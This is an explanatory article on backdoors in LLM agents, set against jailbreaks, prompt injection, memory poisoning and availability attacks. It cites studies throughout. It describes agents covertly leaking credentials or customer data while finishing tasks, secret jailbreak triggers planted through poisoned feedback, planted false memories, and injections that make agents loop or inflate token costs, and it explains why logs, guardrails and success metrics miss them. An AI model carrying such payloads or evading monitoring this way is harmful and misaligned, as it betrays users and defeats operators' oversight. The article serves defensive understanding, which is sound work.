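# Backdoors in LLM agents: hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, and how they differ from jailbreaks and availability attacks

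## What is a backdoor in an LLM agent?

A backdoor in an LLM agent is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only under a hidden condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a topic, a date or a sequence of events. The agent works as its users expect unless the trigger is present. The behaviour that the trigger sets off is called the payload, for example an extra step that sends a customer's address to a stranger's server.

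The word comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a concealed way past a system's normal controls. Backdoors are a practical worry for agents because many developers use a model that somebody else has published, or train one on examples that somebody else has collected. They then connect it to a browser, a company database or a computer's command line. Whoever supplied the model or the examples has had a chance to change what the agent will do.

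### How an agent works

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop. After the user gives an instruction, the model writes a short piece of reasoning, called a thought, and picks an action. The software carries out the action and returns the result, called the observation, to the model, which then writes its next thought. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants every occurrence of the word "error" in a system file. The agent's thought is that it needs to find the file, so it lists the directory. The listing is the observation, and the agent repeats the cycle until it has an answer.

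Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write one turn of the loop as

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's query, $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$, $o_i$ is the observation that follows, and $O$ is the environment, such as a shop or a file system. The policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to each thing the agent might do next, given everything it has seen and done so far. Because every step depends on all the steps before it, one altered action early in a task changes what the agent sees and therefore does later, even if nothing else about the agent is wrong.

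The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, which changes the weights again. For agents, the examples are usually traces, records of tasks that pair each observation with the action that followed it.

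Most actions are tool calls. *Kerkoporta* (2026) defines a tool as a named function that the model can call, together with a fixed description of the inputs it accepts. To call a tool, the model writes structured text containing the tool's name and inputs, and the surrounding software reads that text and runs the function. If a harmful call has a valid name and valid inputs, the software runs it like any other.

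### The definition

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, state the attacker's goal as a policy with two modes:

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weights after the attack are $\theta'$, the trigger is $t$, and the agent's observation is $o$. If $t$ appears anywhere in $o$, the agent follows the malicious policy $\pi^{\dagger}$. Otherwise it follows $\pi^{\star}$, the policy that does what the user asked.

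Someone must have planted the behaviour for it to count as a backdoor, but the formula leaves this condition out. An untampered model with an odd weakness could also satisfy the formula, for example by mishandling orders whenever a date appears in an unusual format. Boisvert and colleagues add the condition by presenting the formula as an adversary's aim. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had drawn the same distinction for image recognition. It described inputs that fool an untampered network as bugs in a non-malicious model, and reserved the word "backdoor" for something an attacker introduces. Behaviour alone may therefore not be enough to identify a backdoor, because an accidental flaw and a planted one could make two agents misbehave on the same inputs. Only evidence of how each agent was made would distinguish them.

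The behaviour must also depend on a condition, the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues use "observation" to cover the user's instructions, web pages and tool output, and the trigger can appear in any of these. Yang and colleagues point out that in older attacks on text models the attacker usually supplied the trigger, whereas an agent's secret trigger can be a common request that ordinary users make without knowing what it sets off. The formula simplifies by making the behaviour switch completely when the trigger appears. A policy actually assigns probabilities to actions, and Boisvert and colleagues require only that the malicious behaviour follow the trigger "with high probability".

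Finally, a backdoored agent must still do its ordinary work well, because the attacker needs people to adopt it. In Gu and colleagues' account of the attack, the user tests the finished model on held-out examples and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a target. They contrast their method with an earlier attack on jointly trained models, which they thought this test would probably expose because it made the model noticeably worse.

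Researchers disagree about where a backdoor must be planted. The formula puts it in the model's weights. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor as hidden malicious behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger activates it, but also includes cases where the attacker leaves the weights alone and tampers with the agent's memory or the results of its tools. This matters in practice because replacing the model would not remove a poisoned memory.

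### One agent, two runs

A hypothetical shopping agent is supposed to compare all brands and buy the product that best fits the request. Someone has planted a backdoor in it that makes it buy from one particular brand when a user asks for headphones. Yang and colleagues built a very similar agent in a simulated shop.

In the first run, a user asks for a kettle under 40 dollars. The agent's thought is to see what the shop has at that price, and its action is to search for kettles under 40 dollars. The observation is a page of kettles from six brands. The agent opens the three that look best, compares their capacity and ratings, and buys one. Nothing it reads contains a trigger, so it follows its normal policy at every step.

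In the second run, with the same weights and the same shop, a user asks for headphones under 40 dollars. This time the agent's first thought is to look for headphones from the favoured brand, and it adds the brand's name to its search. The observation is a page of headphones from that brand alone, which is an accurate result for that search. The agent can then carry out every later step correctly, opening three products, comparing them and buying the best one. The user receives working headphones within the budget.

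The two runs differ from the first action, and that difference causes everything odd about the second run. The agent compared products carefully in both runs, but in the second it compared only the products left by a narrower search. A user who never saw the other brands would have little reason to complain.

### Three measures

Researchers use three numbers to measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the agent carries out the payload. Clean performance is how well the agent does its ordinary tasks when no trigger is present. The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered cases in which the agent carries out the payload anyway.

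A hypothetical example shows why one or two of these are not enough. Suppose the payload is an extra tool call that copies the user's order history to an outside address, and a tester runs four agents on 100 tasks with the trigger and 100 without it.

| Agent | Payload, in 100 triggered tasks | Ordinary tasks done correctly, of 100 | Payload, in 100 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 88 | 0 |
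| Clumsy | 99 | 41 | 0 |
| Leaky | 99 | 87 | 96 |
| Backdoored | 99 | 87 | 0 |

The clumsy, leaky and backdoored agents score the same on attack success. The clumsy agent has poor clean performance, so no buyer would keep it. The leaky agent has good clean performance because it makes its extra call in addition to the correct one and still does what the user asked. Its high false trigger rate distinguishes it from the backdoored agent. Anyone who reads the logs of a few randomly chosen tasks will find an unexplained upload in nearly all of them, without having to guess a trigger.

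Real results can come very close to the last row. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to upload its user's credentials when the trigger was present. The smaller of their two models made the tool call that the user wanted in 88.0% of untriggered conversations, against 87.7% for a comparison model trained on the same conversations without the poisoned ones. The backdoored model's attack success rate was 99.6% and its false trigger rate was 0.3%, each over 1,000 examples. At 10,000 ordinary requests a day, that false trigger rate would mean about 30 uploads without the trigger. In some of their other training runs, the payload appeared in more than a tenth of untriggered cases, and they note that such a model is easy to catch.

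The measured rate of false triggering also depends on which untriggered inputs are tested. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested a film-review classifier with a backdoor triggered by a whole sentence. The backdoor did well on the two measures then in use, with an attack success rate of 96% and clean accuracy within a tenth of a point of a clean model's. But fragments of the sentence, of the kind found in ordinary reviews, also set it off, two of them more than 92% of the time. The paper therefore proposed a "False Triggered Rate", measured on such near misses. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) applies the same idea to a shopping agent whose trigger has several parts, and counts the runs in which the agent misbehaves after seeing only some of them. Near misses are a harder test than everyday requests, so rates measured on the two are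 not directly comparable.

Attack success rates also need a baseline. If the favoured brand makes a quarter of the suitable headphones, a clean agent might buy it 25 times in 100, and the backdoor would account for only 35 points of a 60% attack success rate. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed reporting this difference between the poisoned and the clean model. It found that the trigger was not the main reason for the high success rates of text attacks that used writing style or sentence structure as the trigger. The correction matters most when a clean agent might carry out the payload anyway. In one of the 2024 shopping tests, a clean agent showed the target behaviour 9% of the time by chance, while in the credential experiment the clean models never made the malicious call.

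### From stop signs to agents

Research on backdoors in machine learning began with image recognition. Gu and colleagues studied the risk to people who pay someone else to train a network or who download a trained one. They used the term "backdoor trigger" for the secret property of an input that makes such a network misbehave, and demonstrated the attack on detectors of US traffic signs. The backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unaltered signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a detector without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

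*BadNL* (2020) then applied the idea of hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger activates to text models. It judges an attack by how reliably it produces the wrong label and how well it preserves normal behaviour on clean text. By early 2024, researchers had built backdoors into large language models that generate free text, including the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors persisted through safety training.

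In 2024, Yang and colleagues and Wang, Xue and colleagues both planted backdoors in LLM agents, each team believing it was the first or among the first to do so. Wang, Xue and colleagues' paper, *BadAgent*, tested agents that managed files, navigated websites and shopped. The agents carried out the payload in at least 85% of cases when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. However, the main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against reading them as proof that a tiny amount of poisoned data is enough.

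### What tools add

When a backdoored chatbot produces bad text, a person usually has to believe it or act on it before it causes harm. A backdoored agent can cause harm directly through its tool calls. Pallakonda and colleagues note that a malicious call executes and that its effects may be irreversible. The agent may have deleted a file or sent a password to another machine before anyone reads its reply.

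The harm can also happen outside the conversation. Boisvert and colleagues show a trace in which a retail agent encounters the trigger while helping a customer change an order. The agent sends the customer's personal details to an outside server, then finishes the job and reports the change. Because the agent did what the customer asked, it would pass a check of the finished task.

The damage a payload can do depends on what the agent is allowed to access. Wang and colleagues regard agents as more dangerous than plain language models because agents have permission to use tools. Cutting off outbound network access would block an upload, but Boisvert and colleagues list payloads that would still work, including deleting data, changing permissions and emailing sensitive material through an approved account.

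Tools also make the attacker's job harder in one way, because a tool call with the wrong name or inputs fails, while a clumsy sentence can still mislead a reader. Different agent software expects different formats. *Kerkoporta* treats this as a constraint on the attacker, since a backdoor planted with one format in mind has to produce calls that the victim's software will accept, or the payload never runs.

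## How does a backdoor differ from a jailbreak or a prompt injection?

An agent without a backdoor can still make a harmful tool call. Suppose a company's support agent emails a customer's address to a stranger. The cause could be a jailbreak, in which the person chatting with the agent talked it out of its privacy rules. It could be a prompt injection, in which the agent opened a web page containing a hidden instruction and followed it as if the user had given it. Or it could be a backdoor, in which the model learned in training to send addresses out whenever an order includes gift wrapping. The tool call in the log could be identical in all three cases, but the company would have to look for a different culprit and fix a different problem in each.

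### The three attacks side by side

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user writes an input to get round the restrictions on what the model may produce. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who controls a document, web page or email that the model reads while it works. Some writers also use "prompt injection" for cases where the user types the overriding instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking. An attacker plants a backdoor in the weights earlier, by supplying the training data or the model itself.

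| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Usually the user | Someone who controls content the agent reads | Someone who supplies the model or its training data |
| When | During use | Before or during use | Before use |
| What the attacker alters | The user's own input | Other content that reaches the model | The model |
| Must the attacker be there when the harm happens? | Yes | No, but their text must reach the agent | No |
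| Does the input look suspicious? | Often, but not always | The request looks normal, the content may not | Not necessarily |
| Who usually suffers | Other people, or the agent's operator | The user | The user or the agent's operator |
| Repair | Better refusals, filters on inputs and outputs | Removing the content, limiting what it can make the agent do | Retraining or replacing the model |

A jailbreak requires the attacker to be present, typing prompts to the model. Someone who plants a prompt injection can leave once the page containing it is online, although the agent still has to read that page. A stranger's ordinary request can set off a backdoor, even if its maker published the model a year earlier and has had no contact with it since.

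Jailbreaks and prompt injections are more closely related to each other than either is to a backdoor. A language model receives its instructions and the data it reads as a single stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and treats it as the main mechanism behind both attacks. It attributes backdoors and poisoning to a different weakness, which it also links to agents' failures to maintain context. A model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would resist most prompt injections, but it could still have a backdoor, because a behaviour learned in training needs no instruction to start it.

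### How loud is a jailbreak?

Researchers often describe jailbreaks as easier to notice than backdoors. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes backdoors as "persistent and stealthy", unlike jailbreaks. This is partly true. Someone trying different wordings to find a jailbreak will usually get refusals first, and forty refused requests from one account are easy to spot in a log. Some jailbreaks also look strange, because an automated search can produce a prompt that ends in jumbled words and punctuation no customer would type.

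A jailbreak can also leave few signs in the operator's logs. NIST notes that wordings found by experimenting on a freely downloadable model can also work on a closed one, in which case the failed attempts never appear in the closed model's log. A search for jailbreak wordings can favour text that reads naturally, and people who write jailbreaks by hand often use plain sentences, such as a request to play a role. The operator may therefore see only one fluent message that worked the first time.

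Backdoors are not always hard to notice, either. The trigger in *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) was a random five-character string, which would look odd in a customer's message.

Jailbreaks and backdoors still differ in what the input has to contain. A jailbreaker faces a model that nobody has tampered with, so the jailbreaker's text must contain whatever overcomes the model's refusals. A careful enough reader could find it there, however politely it is phrased. A backdoor's trigger works only because of what happened in training. Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, using a secret word that made their poisoned models answer harmful requests. When they added the same word to requests for a model trained on clean data, its answers became no more harmful.

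The trigger can therefore be something that honest users write every day, such as the request for headphones in the shopping example. A filter that blocked this trigger would block every customer who asked for headphones.

### Why passing one test says little about the other

Jailbreak testers try many ways of getting a model to do what it should refuse, but a backdoored model can easily pass their tests. In the attack that Gao and colleagues study, the poisoned data contains the same harmful requests with and without the trigger. Each request without the trigger is paired with a refusal, so the attacker is in effect giving the model extra safety training on those requests. Many payloads don't involve refusals at all. Buying one brand of headphones breaks no safety rule, so a model that refuses every harmful request could still do it.

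Knowing exactly where a model came from and that nobody tampered with it gives no assurance that it will withstand a clever prompt. Rando and Tramèr point out that researchers keep finding jailbreaks for models that have had extensive safety training.

Repairing a backdoor can even make jailbreaks easier. The obvious repair is to train the model to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. Gao and colleagues warn that heavy training on a few stock refusals may overwrite the finer distinctions that the model uses to recognise sophisticated jailbreaks. Their method therefore minimises a sum of three terms:

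$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-harm}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-safe}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low when the model refuses harmful requests both with and without the suspected trigger. The second penalises the repaired model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on harmful requests without the trigger, and the third does the same for harmless requests. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

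To build the first term, the defender needs a suspected trigger. Gao and colleagues start from a single complaint, which contains a prompt and the unsafe response to it. The defender cannot yet tell whether the prompt contained a trigger or the model's safety training had a gap. The method measures how strongly the probability of that response depends on each piece of the prompt, and takes the most influential pieces as the suspected trigger. The team tried five attacks with each of four datasets on a version of Meta's Llama model. Ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 78% or more in all 20 combinations, while their repair reduced it to 5% or less.

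These are good results for a backdoor that somebody has noticed. The method needs a complaint about a visibly unsafe response, and someone who ended up with the wrong headphones is unlikely to make one. The experiments also poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, so they don't show how well the repair would work on a backdoor created with much less poisoned data.

### Backdoors that work as jailbreaks

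Rando and Tramèr's secret word is both a backdoor trigger and a jailbreak. They attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of safety training. In this method, people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The attacker is one of the people comparing responses, and submits harmful requests that contain the secret word, then marks the more harmful response as better.

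Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, was enough to mislead the reward model. A clean model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer response about 73% of the time. The poisoned model did so 42.5% of the time when the secret word was present and about 74% of the time when it was absent.

Getting the behaviour into the final language model was much harder. For both model sizes Rando and Tramèr tested, the backdoor emerged only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 conversations. With two rounds of the last training stage instead of one, 3% was enough, though the backdoor was weaker. An attack limited to requests about murder also worked at 3%, but carried over poorly to other topics. Rando and Tramèr think that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. Gao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that jailbreak backdoors are highly effective at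 very low poisoning rates, but that describes the reward model better than the final language model.

Once the backdoor was in place, the word made the model comply with harmful requests, even on subjects that the training had not covered. A jailbreaker normally has to search for a prompt that works, but anyone who knew this word could add it to any request. Gao and colleagues call this a "jailbreak backdoor". It makes the model comply with whatever harmful request comes with the trigger, instead of producing the attacker's chosen output as an ordinary backdoor does.

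A secret word that unlocks forbidden answers is clearly a backdoor by origin, since somebody planted it in training and the word does nothing to a clean model. It looks more like a jailbreak in use, because the person typing the word wants the forbidden answer and has to ask for it themselves. The harmful request is visible, so a filter that recognises such requests could stop it even if nobody defending the model knows the secret word. That filter would not help against a backdoor that an innocent user sets off, because the user's request isn't harmful.

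### Memories planted in an assistant

Other attacks behave like backdoors even though nobody has changed the model. Many assistants now save facts about their users, such as a preferred airline, and look them up in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026; presented at the machine learning conference ICML) studied whether an outsider could plant a false memory, an attack it calls "sleeper memory poisoning".

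The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, and has no access to the model, the memory store or any later conversation. Text in the document gets the assistant to save a false claim about the user to its memory, such as that they prefer a certain brand of drink or always want their exported files uploaded to a certain address. The claim has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

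The attack has to get through three stages, so the researchers define its success as the average of a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, I_{\text{inj}} \cdot I_{\text{ret}} \cdot I_{\text{use}} \,\right]$$

Each $I$ equals 1 if its stage succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the product is zero unless the system saves the false memory (injection), recalls it in a later conversation (retrieval), and acts on it (use).

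For the first stage, they built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory, using documents from 15 sources such as news articles, legal filings and code. The memory was meant to change how the assistant talked in 500 pairs and how it used its tools in the other 200. They then tested 400 of the memories in new conversations that didn't include the original document. Half of these conversations were on a subject related to the memory. The results below are for the memories aimed at tool use, in a setup where each assistant saved its own memories and a separate program chose which to retrieve.

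| Share of cases | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the false memory | 91.5% | 6.5% | 67.0% |
| Retrieved it, related task | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Retrieved it, unrelated task | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| Acted on it once retrieved, related task | 79% | 60% | 89% |
| Acted on it once retrieved, unrelated task | 13% | 6% | 17% |

The subject of the later task works much like a trigger. The false memory nearly always came up when the task was related to it and seldom did otherwise. When it did come up in an unrelated task, the assistants mostly ignored it. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false memory does the most damage when it resembles useful background, because the assistant can then act on it while appearing to do what the user asked.

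The most prominent figure in *Hidden in Memory* is that, in all six models tested, the assistants acted on a retrieved memory in 60% to 89% of related agent tasks. The conference's abstract gives this as a share of successful injections, but the full paper counts only cases in which the memory had also been retrieved. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the rates of saving, retrieving and acting on the memory gives about 4% (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60), because the model rarely saved it. Across the models, the paper reports that the whole attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

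They also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. They had picked these 25 from attacks that had already succeeded, so the test shows that the problem exists in real products but doesn't measure how often a new attack would work.

Developers can instruct an assistant not to follow instructions in documents to save memories. A version of this instruction refined by an automated method stopped every attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Kimi K2.6, it cut the rate of saving false memories about conversation from 95% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker could adapt to the defence.

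In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that look up past cases in a database before deciding what to do. Such a database typically represents each text as a list of numbers, with similar texts given similar numbers, and returns the records closest to the user's request. Chen and colleagues added a few malicious records and chose a trigger phrase that would make any request containing it numerically close to those records. The agent then retrieved examples of the attacker's chosen action, such as a driving agent stopping suddenly, and copied them.

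With less than 0.1% of the database poisoned, the agents retrieved the malicious records in 82% of triggered cases. The attack achieved its final effect in 63%, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The abstract reports an average attack success rate of over 80%, which is closer to the retrieval figure. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the database, which is more access than the later sleeper attack needed. They also let the attacker inspect the software that turns text into numbers, although the trigger often worked with other such software too.

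Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, describe an attack that doesn't require the attacker to write to the database. The attacker talks to the agent, which decides for itself what to remember. The attack success rate was up to 95%. They are particularly concerned about workplace assistants that keep one memory for a whole team. One member, or someone who has taken over a member's account, could plant a memory that affects everyone else.

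### Must a backdoor be in the weights?

Wang, Yang and colleagues call their planted memories backdoors, as do Chen and colleagues. Others reserve the word for changes to the model. Dai and colleagues treat "agent backdoors" and "persistent memory attacks" as separate lines of research. *ER-MIA* (2026), another study of false memories, compares them to "persistent prompts" and discusses backdoors separately, as a product of malicious training data. In *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents*, Ching-Yu Kao of the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC calls the attack a "dormant injection", which classes it as a kind of prompt injection.

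Even a single paper can use the term "backdoor" inconsistently. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) classifies backdoors as attacks on the training phase, but its list of backdoors includes false documents in a database and malicious instructions in the prompt of a customised model, neither of which requires any training.

The case for the broad usage starts with how the agent behaves. Chen and colleagues require their attack to meet the same two conditions that define a backdoor in the weights: the agent acts harmfully when the trigger is present and works normally when it is absent. A tester who can only watch the agent would have trouble telling the two attacks apart. Feng and colleagues add that an agent is more than its model. Plans, retrieved memories and tool results all feed into later steps, so a trigger that enters through any of them can affect what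 follows. The owner of a misbehaving agent may not care much at first which part somebody tampered with.

Three practical differences support the narrow usage. Planting a behaviour in the weights requires influence over the model's training or distribution, while planting a false memory may only require the user to open a document. A false memory is usually a readable sentence in a store that the owner can search, whereas nobody can find a backdoor by reading through billions of weights. The two also need different repairs, because replacing the model doesn't remove a false memory and deleting the memory doesn't change the weights.

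The broad usage also lacks a clear boundary. Suppose a web page contains instructions for an agent to leak data, but only if the user mentions an invoice. The behaviour is planted, conditional and otherwise absent, so this ordinary prompt injection would count as a backdoor by the behavioural test. Requiring the behaviour to outlast the content that delivered it would exclude the web page but still include the sleeper memories. Feng and colleagues do not require this, and their list of agent backdoors includes attacks whose persistence they rate as short-term.

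But the weights don't always give a clear dividing line either. Some newer models have a built-in memory component, made of tables of numbers that the model looks up as it runs. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor that alters only this component and makes the model stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger appears. Depending on the model, the component may be a separate file that the owner can swap or part of the same checkpoint as the rest of the model. The same kind of tampering could therefore change the model's weights in one product and an add-on in another.

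Dai and colleagues' own attack needs both a fine-tuned model and the agent's memory. They fine-tuned four models to steal data over several sessions, for cases where the agent never has file and network access at the same time. After seeing the trigger once, the agent notes in its memory that the attack has begun. It copies the target data into memory in a session with file access, then sends it out in a later session with network access. The agents completed the whole sequence correctly in 72% to 95% of triggered runs, depending on the model. Clearing the memory partway through should stop the theft in progress, but the model would still respond to the trigger the next time it appeared.

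"A backdoor in the weights" or "a backdoor in memory" is more useful to an investigator than "backdoor" alone, because the longer phrase specifies what to replace. With planted memories, the investigator may also need to find the document that delivered them, since the assistant could read it again and save the same false memory. That may be difficult, as Kao reports that in early tests on financial agents, the source of a dormant injection was often impossible to trace reliably.

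## How does a backdoor differ from an attack on availability?

In computer security, an attack on integrity makes a system do the wrong thing, while an attack on availability makes it fail, slow down or become too costly to use. Backdoors are usually attacks on integrity, because the agent keeps working but occasionally does something for the attacker.

### How NIST sorts the attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST report that supplied the definition of a jailbreak above, sort attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve. For generative AI they distinguish four goals:

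- An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system.
- An integrity violation makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants.
- A privacy compromise exposes restricted information.
- Misuse enablement gets round the limits that the owner has set on the system's use. Jailbreaks belong here.

Poisoning can serve several of these goals. Availability poisoning makes a model worse on all inputs. In the report's early example, an attacker filled spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate mail, and a filter that does this often enough is useless. Backdoor poisoning affects only inputs that contain the trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues class it as an integrity violation.

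They add that availability poisoning is usually detectable from standard performance measures such as accuracy, because it sharply lowers them. A successful backdoor leaves those measures almost unchanged.

The categories describe goals, so one technique can fall under several of them. A backdoor that leaks customers' addresses compromises privacy as well as integrity. Prompt injection can also attack availability. An attacker might hide text on a web page that instructs the agent to do a long, pointless task before answering, not to use its search tool, or to write its output in a form that makes later tool calls fail.

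### Agents that go round in circles

Even without an attacker, agents sometimes keep repeating an action because they lack the information to move on. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make this happen more often by adding text to the user's instruction that pushed the agent to repeat itself. They ran agents on 144 test cases with simulated tools. The table shows the share of tasks that failed.

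| Model behind the agent | No attack | Loop attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| Claude-2 | 10.5% | 88.1% |

They also tried to make the GPT-3.5 agent carry out a harmless but irrelevant action, which raised its failure rate to 26.4%. This attack is hard to place in NIST's scheme because the agent does what the attacker chose, as in an integrity violation, but the purpose is to stop it from finishing its work.

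An attacker who controls the user's own instruction has a lot of access. When the attack text was instead in an email that a working Gmail agent had to read, the loop attack succeeded in only 20% of cases and the irrelevant-action attack in 60%. An agent that analysed spreadsheets ignored both attacks when they came in a file.

The attacks could still spread between agents when the attacker controlled one agent and its output went to others. Between Gmail agents, the loop attack succeeded in 30% of cases and the irrelevant action in 50%. When the spreadsheet agent passed its results to a Gmail agent, the rates were 80% and 75%. So an agent that resists an attack hidden in its files can still pass one on if the attacker has direct access to it.

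The models in these experiments are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Loops are still a concern. *Bounded Autonomy* (November 2026), a study of defences, considers three attack strategies: using errors to induce loops, feeding the agent redundant material that stays in its context and adds to the cost of every later step, and feeding it tool results that are far too large.

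### Correct answers at a much higher cost

An availability attack can also let the agent finish its task. Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and an attacker can make that reasoning longer. This raises the bill, because providers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. The OverThink attack of Kumar and colleagues (2025) plants difficult but irrelevant problems in documents that a model retrieves, so that the model works on them before answering the user's question.

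The software limits each response to a maximum of $M$ tokens, so an attack on a single response can use at most $M$, while an attack that makes the agent produce $n$ responses can use up to $nM$. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this difference in *Beyond Max Tokens*. They altered the text that a tool server, a program offering tools to agents, sends back to its callers, so that the agent made a series of long, unnecessary calls before receiving the correct result.

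Each response could use up to 16,384 tokens, so six calls could use about 98,000. Across six models and two sets of test tasks, the attacked agents wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per task. The largest increase was 658-fold, for a model that normally needed 87 tokens, and the smallest was about 66-fold. Energy use rose roughly 100- to 560-fold. Other work running on the same machines slowed by about half, so people who never used the altered tool would also have noticed a delay.

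Agents still completed most tasks under attack. With one Llama model, the agent normally completed 98.1% of one task set, and under attack it both made the long calls and completed the task in 96.2% of cases. The gap between these two measures was wider for other models, reaching 19 percentage points, although Zhou and colleagues describe success as staying close to normal. Some users would have seen failures as well as delays.

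The 658-fold figure comes from a simulator with simple tasks that each needed one tool, so it should not be read as a forecast of real bills. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) collects several published figures, including one from *Clawdrain* (2026), and notes that the studies measure different things. *Clawdrain* tested a malicious add-on for OpenClaw agents in a realistic deployment with a real paid service. Token use rose six- to sevenfold, or about ninefold in a costly configuration where the attack failed. These increases are far smaller than the simulator's, but most companies would still notice a sevenfold rise in what they pay for an agent.

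### Why these attacks show themselves

Companies that run agents generally track how many tasks fail, how long tasks take and what they cost. An availability attack does its damage by making these figures worse, so this tracking can reveal it.

The text of an availability attack may give no warning. Zhang and colleagues asked the model behind their agent whether each injected instruction was harmful or broke its usage policy. It flagged every instruction to steal data but none of the instructions to loop. Asking about deliberate malfunctions caught only 20% of the loop attacks when the model saw the whole prompt. The attacks would still have been visible in the agent's failure rate, which rose almost fourfold.

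Zhou and colleagues found the same contrast. Guardrail models that read the full record of a task flagged their attack less than 3% of the time, since the record contained nothing offensive or dangerous. The token count, however, was at least 65 times higher than normal. Limits on tokens or tool calls reduced the resources used but did not reliably stop the attack, which tended to use up whatever the limit allowed.

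However, an operator has to monitor resource use to notice the attack. *Clawdrain* points out that evaluations rarely separate an agent's resource use from task completion. Someone who checks only the final answers could miss Zhou and colleagues' attack until the bill arrives. Even then, the operator could not tell the cause from the bill alone, and might first suspect a software update or a run of difficult requests.

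### Ten thousand tasks

A typical backdoor and a typical availability attack appear differently in these figures. Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 customer requests a week and normally completes 9,000. An availability attack that halves its success rate would reduce that to 4,500. A backdoor might make the agent send a customer's details to an outside address during ten tasks, but the agent would still complete all ten, so the total would not fall.

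| | Normal week | Availability attack | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9,000 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Success rate | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Tasks that leak data | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The number of completed tasks varies a little from week to week by chance. If each task independently has a 90% chance of success, the standard deviation, a measure of the usual size of this variation, is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 30 \text{ tasks.}$$

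The availability attack removes 4,500 completed tasks, which is 150 times the normal variation, while the backdoor removes none. Even if the leaks had ruined all ten tasks, the loss would have been well within the normal variation. Tracking cost would not reveal the backdoor either. If the agent makes six tool calls per task, the ten uploads raise the weekly total from 60,000 calls to 60,010.

Even if the availability attack affected only ten tasks, like the backdoor, instead of thousands, the two could still differ in how much harm they do. Both would be lost in the weekly variation in the success rate. The availability attack would usually do little harm, since ten customers would have to ask again, but ten leaked records could include a password that opens the company's whole database. A backdoor can therefore be serious yet small enough to miss, because the success rate reflects most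 of the harm from an availability attack but none of the harm from the leak.

### Backdoors that slow a model down

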